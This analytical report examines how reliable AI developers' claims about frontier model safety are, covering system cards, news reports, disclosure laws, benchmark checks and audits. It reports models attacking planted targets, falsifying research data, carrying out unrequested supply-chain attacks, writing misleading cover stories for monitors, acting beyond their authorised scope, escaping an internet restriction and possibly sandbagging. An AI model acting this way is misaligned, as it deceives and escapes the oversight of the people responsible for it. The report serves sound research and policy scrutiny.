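| Simulated behavior | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target during a hard hacking task | OpenAI | 0% | 56% |
| Serious misbehavior in coding work | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Falsifying data in a research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
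| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

These results can all be correct, because they describe different situations. Astra seems to obey clear prohibitions nearly always, which supports the part of OpenAI's claim about explicit restrictions. It is much less reliable when it has to work out that something is forbidden, so the part about staying within its authorised scope was too broad. Even the 0.4% rate would matter in large operations. At that rate, about five of 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the Hugging Face incident, would attack an outsider.

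Socket criticised OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although OpenAI reported them in the system card. As with Mythos, the announcement was more flattering than the system card.

The study is weaker evidence of Astra's hacking ability. A software maintainer played by a language model may be easier to fool than a real one, and Astra did not have to defeat any real defences. Because UK AISI counted completed attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate could mean that it tried less often or failed more often.

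Astra frequently considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. The results are much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it knows that its targets are fake. But UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. UK AISI was running further experiments on this question.

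The same problem affects OpenAI's finding of zero attacks on planted targets, since a model may avoid a target only because it suspects a trap. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. It made further changes on 22 and 29 September, but its revision log lists no change to the Critical rating.

UK AISI's 29.2% is also not an estimate of how often Astra attacks outsiders when customers use it. The released product has its classifiers on, and OpenAI added a monitor that can stop the model when it appears to exceed its instructions. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss some cases and can intervene too late to prevent a harmful action.

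## Unreleased models: staff accounts, company statements and legal reporting duties

Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra each had a system card and at least some outside testing. A model that stays inside the company often has neither, so the public learns about it from employees who talk to reporters and from whatever the company chooses to say. Governments have begun to require reports on such models, but most go only to officials.

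### What the sources told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). She cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates".

The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. They also described a debate about whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

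Mills seldom says which source supplied which statement, so it is hard to tell whether the statements about control and hidden reasoning come from people who ran the tests or from colleagues who heard about them later. A researcher who watched a model mislead its monitor could name the test and describe what the model wrote, but the article includes no such account. Sources could also know about the debate without having worked with the model, and some who described it were outside the two companies.

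The one researcher Mills quotes directly predicted that if developers keep going until their models are smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This may well be right, but it concerns future models, and Mills notes that the internal ones have not yet far surpassed people in nearly every field. The calls to stop training and the fears about executives are opinions. They deserve attention because people inside the companies probably know more about the models than anyone else, but other insiders, who presumably had similar information, told Mills that the problem could be fixed.

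Outsiders have a better chance of checking Mills's public examples. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had called it "a claimed Lean proof" three days earlier (Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof, so other mathematicians can test the claim without trusting Anthropic. The proof doesn't show how much the mathematician contributed, and it is little evidence of what the model could do in hacking or biology.

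Mills also attributed the Hugging Face break-in to unreleased models. Fortune had reported in September that a model OpenAI has never named played a key role, and that the company had since deactivated it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, was also involved, so the break-in doesn't show that the danger is confined to models the public can't use.

Neither company denied the story in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining (the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text) to improve security. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI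 Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic's shares fell below the price of its initial public offering (IPO) that morning, so the company had a reason to correct a false story. The lack of a denial therefore slightly supports the account, but it doesn't confirm the details, since Anthropic's leaders had been giving similar warnings in public for months and its spokesperson did not discuss any particular test.

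### How much two dozen unnamed sources add

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the staff at two large companies. If the companies had 8,000 employees between them and only 2% thought the newest models were too dangerous to release, a reporter could still choose from 160 people. It would be accurate to call them "many employees", even though they were a small minority. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, and a reporter working on a safety story is more likely to call them. Mills did not say how many people she had approached or how many had disagreed.

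The sources may also not be independent of one another. Suppose each person's account is 1.5 times as likely if a model is out of control as if it isn't. Twenty-four independent accounts would multiply the odds that the model is out of control by about 17,000 (1.5^24). If all 24 people had read the same internal memo, their accounts together would multiply the odds by little more than 1.5. The true figure is somewhere between, and readers can't work it out without knowing what each person saw.

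Anonymity makes it easier both to tell the truth and to exaggerate. Employees who talk to a reporter risk losing their jobs if they are identified, which suggests that they are sincere. But an anonymous source who turns out to be wrong doesn't lose any public reputation. Mills knows who her sources are and could judge their positions, but readers have to rely on her judgement.

Employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet about danger, so their warnings are somewhat more credible than their praise. But they may have other motives. Someone who has lost an internal argument about safety can try to win it in the press, and people who took a job because they feared AI may be quicker to see danger in an ambiguous result. Even sincere and well-informed staff can misjudge a model, as Anthropic found when it followed up on early claims about what Mythos Preview had done by itself.

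Some readers overstated the account. In *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, Farrell (2026) wrote that the models' reasoning made them a danger to humanity, which Mills had not attributed to anyone. Senator Brian Schatz called the alarm nearly universal, but the article can't show that. Representative Greg Casar responded more usefully, saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. In a hearing, members of Congress could ask each witness, under oath, what he or she had personally seen.

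The article is good evidence that serious people at both companies are worried about control, and reasonable evidence that tests have given them reason to worry. It contains no results that a bank or government could use to estimate what the unreleased models can do.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months earlier, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, explained why on the record.

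Press accounts of the tests sounded worse than Jain's own words. Reporters wrote that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, carried on without asking for permission and used external tools in unsafe ways. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on "how it communicates back to the user". The two descriptions are compatible, but "deceptive" suggests that the model meant to mislead. A model can also misreport its work by mistake, and the tests may not have distinguished the two.

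According to Mint, Jain said the new model was less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became hard, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. This explanation makes the account more believable, because a model trained to finish difficult tasks could easily learn to ignore obstacles that people had put there on purpose.

OpenAI released no scores with the explanation. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name, according to The Free Press Journal. An outsider can't tell whether the model misbehaved in one run out of 20 or one out of 2,000, or how close it came to the standard for release.

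The decision is also weak evidence about misuse risk. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, and Jain did not claim that it was better at hacking or biology than the model already on sale. Some news stories confused the two Astra models. Ray repeated OpenAI's description of "the Astra model" as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity, which the company had written about GPT-6 Astra. Mint cited GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating and UK AISI's tests of it as support for the new concerns. OpenAI's safety team may have been worried about similar behavior, but tests of GPT-6 Astra are at best indirect evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

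Cancelling a flagship product the day before a developer conference is embarrassing and costs money, so it is good evidence that OpenAI had found a real problem in testing. OpenAI lost less than headlines about a scrapped model suggested. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem and train for better behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

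Jain's account deserves more weight than any single statement in the Axios article because Jain was responsible for the tests, spoke under a real name, and admitted a failure in a product the company had wanted to sell. Mills's sources may have known about worse problems that no executive would volunteer, which is the main reason to take anonymous accounts seriously.

### What developers have volunteered

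OpenAI has disclosed a fair amount about how it controls models before release. It says it tightened isolation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, encrypted saved copies, monitored everything the models did and required them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. The GPT-6.2 card has a separate section on internal deployment. Outsiders would need access to the company's systems to find out how well these procedures work.

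A report about an incident can tell outsiders more than a company's statement that it monitors its models. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around a restriction on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI says that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can tell from these timings that the monitoring worked and that the response was slow.

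The most unusual disclosure came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity scores of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Each score is the logarithm of a model's perplexity per token (a word or a piece of one), and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and an unnamed model behind a run of new mathematical results about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47% (e^−0.99, e^−0.91 and e^−0.76).

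Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based partly on this measure, and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The limit would also apply to OpenAI, but a company near the front has less to lose from a rule that stops everyone than those behind it.

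OpenAI kept the test text, a fixed snapshot of its own code, out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If some of that code had entered the training data, the newer models would look better than they are, and only OpenAI could find out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Scores per token are hard to compare across such a change, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions but each one is harder. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the trend was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

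With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same text, split in the same way. It reported a score of 0.819, which it said was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that another company could use the test and get a plausible score. But Microsoft tested its own model, so its result doesn't verify OpenAI's scores. Microsoft is also a longtime investor in OpenAI.

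Even accurate scores would be a poor measure of misuse risk. Mowshowitz reads the graph as giving GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost the same score, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart and the later model could do far more. This is because, as Pachocki acknowledges, training a model to reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. A government that saw only these scores would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

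### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, is the American law that deals most directly with unreleased models. As enacted in 2025, most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

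The public doesn't see the quarterly summaries, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, meaning they make it available to others. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so this part of the law did not require the company to publish a report on it. Officials may have learned more about the model from the summaries, but the law does not require those to describe each model separately.

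Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Mills's sources described something close to one kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the behavior at Anthropic or OpenAI met all of these conditions, the company should already have reported it to California. Those reports are also confidential, although the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

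SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 doesn't protect conversations with journalists, so Mills's sources could not have relied on it when they spoke to her, though other laws may have protected some of them.

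New York's broadly similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which can be well before release. Under the voluntary code of practice, companies send the Commission's AI Office a detailed model report when they put a model on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that this report must describe how the company has used the model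 to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so much of it may not apply to a model that a company never sells.

| | Officials receive | The public receives |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Safety framework; a report when a model is deployed; yearly incident summary from 2027 |
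| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Regular risk reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework |
| EU AI Act and code | Early notice of large models; full model reports; incident reports | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

### What liability changes

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limits will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

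A penalty makes a claim more informative if it discourages false statements more than true ones. Suppose 95% of developers with well-controlled models would say that their controls work, and 80% of developers with badly controlled models would say the same. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so the claim would raise an initial 50% estimate that a model is well controlled to only 54%. If fear of a lawsuit cuts the 80% to 30% and leaves the 95% unchanged, the ratio rises to about 3.2 and the resulting estimate to 76%.

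The fine alone is too small to have that effect. Anthropic reported annual revenue of $30 billion in April, and at that rate $1 million is less than 18 minutes of sales. An investigation that exposed internal records would be a far bigger threat, and developers also face other kinds of lawsuit. Farrell reports that California sued OpenAI in November and called it a "public nuisance". The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, 3% would be $900 million.

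Liability is a weak check on vague statements. A prosecutor could try to prove that a company lied about a test score, but would struggle to prove that a risk it called "low" was moderate. SB 53 also excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which protects honest mistakes but makes careless optimism harder to punish. Its ban also mostly excludes boasts about capability. Anthropic's leaked description of Mythos as "far ahead" of other models in cyber would be covered only if it counted as a statement about catastrophic risk.

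Omissions are harder still. Leaving out a fact can make a statement misleading, but a company that stays silent about a model has usually made no statement. Mandatory reports reduce this problem by requiring developers to tell officials something. In the EU, the Commission can also fine a company that gives incomplete information in response to a request for documents, but it has to know what to ask for.

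Anthropic's IPO shows both the benefit and the limits of stricter liability. Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in the documents a company files to sell shares. Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies have a strong incentive to list every danger they can think of, because investors are more likely to sue over a risk that was left out, so a company would probably include this warning whether its executives thought the danger was 1% or 30%.

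Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for slower development, but the company also stated in the filing that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz quotes it. Anthropic made clear, in a document that could expose it to a lawsuit, that it was not promising to slow down.

Strict liability can also discourage useful disclosure. Mowshowitz, a blogger, suggests that Anthropic may be unable to publish perplexity scores like OpenAI's for now, because it is in a quiet period until 14 December and investors could ask why the prospectus left the figures out. He is guessing about securities law, and Anthropic may simply prefer not to publish. If he is right, Anthropic's silence would not be a sign that the scores are alarming.

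### Proposals for reports on internal use

Charnock and colleagues found in April 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which information about internal use developers should disclose or make public, which leaves developers to decide what their reports should contain. The researchers proposed questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Under capabilities, a developer would report how its internal models differ from its public ones, including any sudden advance in areas such as cyber offence. It would also report scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research, and the share of computing power used to run internal models. Under usage, it would report what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The governance questions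 cover which uses the company forbids and roughly how many employees have access.

The questions about safeguards would be particularly useful for checking the account in Axios. One is whether the developer has deliberately tried to get a model to fool its monitors consistently. If a company answered with the number of attempts and successes, regulators could compare its answer with what employees say. If it reported no successes and employees then described many, investigators would know to examine that discrepancy.

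Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of how a company uses its models could help rivals copy its methods, and that news that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research could make competitors speed up. Hackers, or a model trying to avoid oversight, could also learn from a description of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish only short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. Under their proposal, developers would update their test scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

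Much of what Charnock and colleagues propose looks practical, since companies already publish some of it voluntarily. They give the example of Anthropic, which released test results for Mythos Preview without offering the model for general sale. The test scores are a weaker part of the plan. The two tests they recommend, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, measure research and programming, so they would provide little information about biological weapons. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for either test to be informative.

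The answers would still be self-reported unless someone checked them. In one such check this year, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. If Anthropic had filled in a questionnaire about those systems beforehand, it could have answered honestly and still left out all of these vulnerabilities.

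## How accurate developers' reports are across many models

The cases so far are well known partly because something unusual happened in them, so they can't show how accurate developers' reports normally are. Outsiders can estimate that only by repeating the same test on many companies' models and comparing the results with what the companies reported. Such comparisons exist for ordinary test scores but hardly at all for dangerous capabilities.

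### Reported scores and independent runs

Epoch AI checked eight scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. For each developer, it chose the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that Epoch AI had also tested.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
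| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Six of the scores developers reported were higher than Epoch's and two were lower. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

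Epoch could only have detected fairly large exaggerations. Its scores have standard errors of about two to three points, so a developer would have had to inflate a score by roughly four to six points for the difference to be significant. Mistral hadn't reported a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral, six of the seven reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If differences in either direction were equally likely, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers may therefore be overstating their scores slightly, for instance by publishing the better of two runs, but a difference of one point would hardly affect anyone's decisions.

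Epoch's method can't detect whether a model saw the questions during training, because that would inflate its scores on both tests. METR checked for this in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) by giving DeepSeek-V3 the original questions, reworded versions, and 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never made public. The model did about equally well on all three sets. A score on 18 questions can easily be off by 20 points, so the private questions would have revealed only a large drop, but the similar score on the reworded questions also suggests that the original score wasn't inflated.

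Developers sometimes correct small errors themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 74.72% to 74.01%. An improved check had found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

### Why public scores are the easy case

Epoch's comparison covers only claims that outsiders can easily check. A developer that exaggerates its GPQA score can expect someone to notice, because the questions are public and anyone can pay to use the model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how accurately developers report results that are harder to check.

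Outsiders can't easily repeat a test of dangerous capabilities, because the questions are often private and developers usually test a model version they don't sell. In the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it considered them sensitive. It gave its full assessment only to outside testing partners.

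Developers might understate their models' dangerous abilities even if Epoch had proved that they never exaggerate science scores, because a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can delay a launch instead of helping sales.

### One model, two scores

An honest score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own system for managing context, the text a model has available as it works.

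The standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The full test also cost less with the second harness, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

Both scores are correct. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all the models use the same harness, while the 99.9% is better for estimating the most Astra can do. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but in a test that did, the higher score would usually matter more for misuse risk, since attackers can choose whatever settings work best.

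Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. The fair comparison shows an eightfold increase, while the mixed one shows a nearly thirteenfold increase. OpenAI's launch post gave only the 99.9% in its opening. Buntz (2026) gave both results in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

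In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with settings that let it keep its reasoning and compress long conversations. Sol would therefore probably have scored well above 7.8% with Astra's better harness, so part of the apparent improvement between the two models came from the harness.

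Test conditions can even reverse a ranking. Google's announcement of its older PaLM model made the model look better than it was, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers, but it often made PaLM's worse, and most people later considered GPT-3.5 better. Asterisk adds that such exaggeration needn't be deliberate, because it is hard to know how good a model is.

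### Scores that were too low

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on a set of games did little harm. A score that is too low on a test of dangerous capabilities is more serious, because a developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. The best-known examples come from *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) and concern models from 2024 and early 2025. Two of them look rather different in the original reports.

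One example involves RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting solution it was given, and 1 means it matched a human expert. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic scored a model often called Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had earlier scored it at 0.51 on the same subset of tasks. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in the company's own test. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

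METR's score was double Anthropic's, but the two did not run the same test. METR's score came first, and Anthropic had modified the four tasks it used. Anthropic warned in the system card that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic had done a worse job of elicitation, which is plausible but not certain. Even METR's 0.51 was well below an expert's score, so it would not by itself have shown that the model could replace an expert.

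The best models have since become much better at RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists an average score of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's tests. That average counts each attempt only as a success or a failure, so it can't be compared with the 2025 scores.

Another example is Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024). Published in April, it tested models from several companies on cybersecurity and concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, raised the best score on one set of these tests from 0.05 to 1.00. Both scores were for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so Meta had underestimated a competitor's model and was probably not trying to hide a danger in its own product.

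Meta's test required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason, use tools and check their work. They also repeated the original test, so readers can separate the effect of better methods from that of more attempts.

| Model | Original method, 1 attempt | Original method, 20 attempts | Better method, 1 attempt | Better method, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
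| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo perform equally poorly with the original method, however many attempts they get. With the better method, GPT-4 Turbo solves everything, while GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improves. A weak test can therefore hide the difference between an older model and a much more capable one, which a developer watching for new dangers needs to see.

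Better methods can also produce misleadingly high scores. In another set of tests, Glazunov and Brand raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.76, then found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. Without that solution, the score fell to 0.55. They also thought models still had to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta was probably right that the models weren't dangerous yet, but its tests were too weak to show it.

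In Stein-Perlman's third example, Google DeepMind raised a model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Both figures could be accurate. A model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries, and a user who can recognise a good answer needs only one success.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they can't show how common large errors are. The clearest equivalent from 2026 is GPT-5.6 Sol's tripled score, but in that case the developer found that an outside organisation's harness had understated its model. No published retest appears to have changed a 2026 result on dangerous capabilities nearly as much as Glazunov and Brand changed Meta's. Developers may have become better at elicitation, or outsiders may lack the access needed to check. Models could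 also underperform deliberately, which is one reason Redwood Research considers current tests for hidden abilities weak.

### Conclusions without enough support

A developer can report a score accurately and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. This was Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the 2025 reports. OpenAI, for example, said its models were not dangerous at hacking partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level puzzles. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, but OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient.

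Anthropic stated in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, could no longer rule out danger because the model scored too well on it. Stein-Perlman found that the company used the test again for Claude 4 without repeating this warning. The scores may have been correct both times, but someone who read only the later card would have given its scores too much weight.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule tried to measure how often such claims have enough support. The study covers 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). Mahule rated 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

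These figures are weak evidence about the largest developers. The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project. A hobbyist's one-page description has little in common with a 200-page system card from Anthropic. An unsubstantiated claim may also be true. The study is useful mainly as a warning against trusting a safety claim just because it appears in a model card.

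Safety frameworks could help by committing developers in advance to particular tests and disclosures, but most are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

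Independent checks were particularly weak. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and phrases such as "as appropriate" left many important decisions to the company. Stelling and colleagues graded written promises, so their scores would be too low for a company that does more than it promises and too high for one that breaks its promises. Some of the policies, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

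### When to treat silence as bad news

Outsiders also have to decide what to infer when a developer doesn't publish a result. According to a well-known argument in economics, they should assume the worst, and if they do, honest firms will end up disclosing everything.

Suppose every developer has run the same safety test and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with 100 the safest. Publishing is free and nobody can lie. If no one publishes, outsiders assume that each developer scored the average, 50. Every developer that scored above 50 can improve its reputation by publishing. Once they do, the average among the rest is 25, so those above 25 publish too, followed by those above 12.5. In the end, only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish, and outsiders are right to assume that silence means a score of zero.

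This hasn't happened in AI. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they explained the context of their tests, from 0 (no explanation) to 2 (a full account). The average was 0.86. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model scored only 0.22, but R1 still became very popular. The argument depends on several conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

Outsiders have to know which tests a developer has run. Suppose that 25 of 100 developers never ran the safety test and outsiders can't tell which ones. The 25 developers with the worst scores, all below about 33, can then keep quiet. Outsiders assume that each of the 50 silent developers would score about 33, the group's average, so a developer hiding a lower score wouldn't gain by publishing it. People notice when a developer leaves out a popular benchmark, but not when it leaves out a private biology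 test they have never heard of.

To interpret a missing score, outsiders also have to know which result the developer would want to hide. A low score on a coding benchmark is bad for sales, so if a developer leaves out its coding score, the model probably did poorly. A missing hacking score is harder to interpret, because the developer could be hiding a weak product from customers or a dangerous one from regulators.

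The disclosures must also be verifiable. If a developer that scored 10 can safely claim 90, published scores no longer separate good developers from bad ones. Legal penalties discourage false claims only when the claims are specific enough to disprove.

Finally, publishing detailed results about weapons could help an attacker, contrary to the argument's assumption that publishing does no harm. For nuclear weapons, the developer may not know the details. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had tested Anthropic's models but gave the company only high-level results, to protect secret information. The security reason for withholding results is strongest for the most dangerous ones, which a dishonest developer would also most want to hide.

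If a developer leaves a standard public test out of its report on a product, that is fairly good evidence that the product did poorly on it. Leaving out a private test of dangerous capabilities is weak evidence about the result, because honest and dishonest developers both keep quiet about these tests.

### What an auditor would add

An independent auditor could find out which tests a developer ran, check the results against the original records and keep the dangerous details secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors do this for whole companies, including their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

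| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice; proposed as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
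| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines its systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even at the level proposed for the leading companies, a determined developer might therefore be able to deceive its auditor. The audit should still catch many honest mistakes and weak arguments, which are probably more common than fraud.

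METR's recent work for Anthropic shows what private access can add. METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR says Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but disagreed with Anthropic about how strong its reasoning was in several places. Readers of the public report could have raised some of the same objections, but couldn't have known whether the missing passages answered them.

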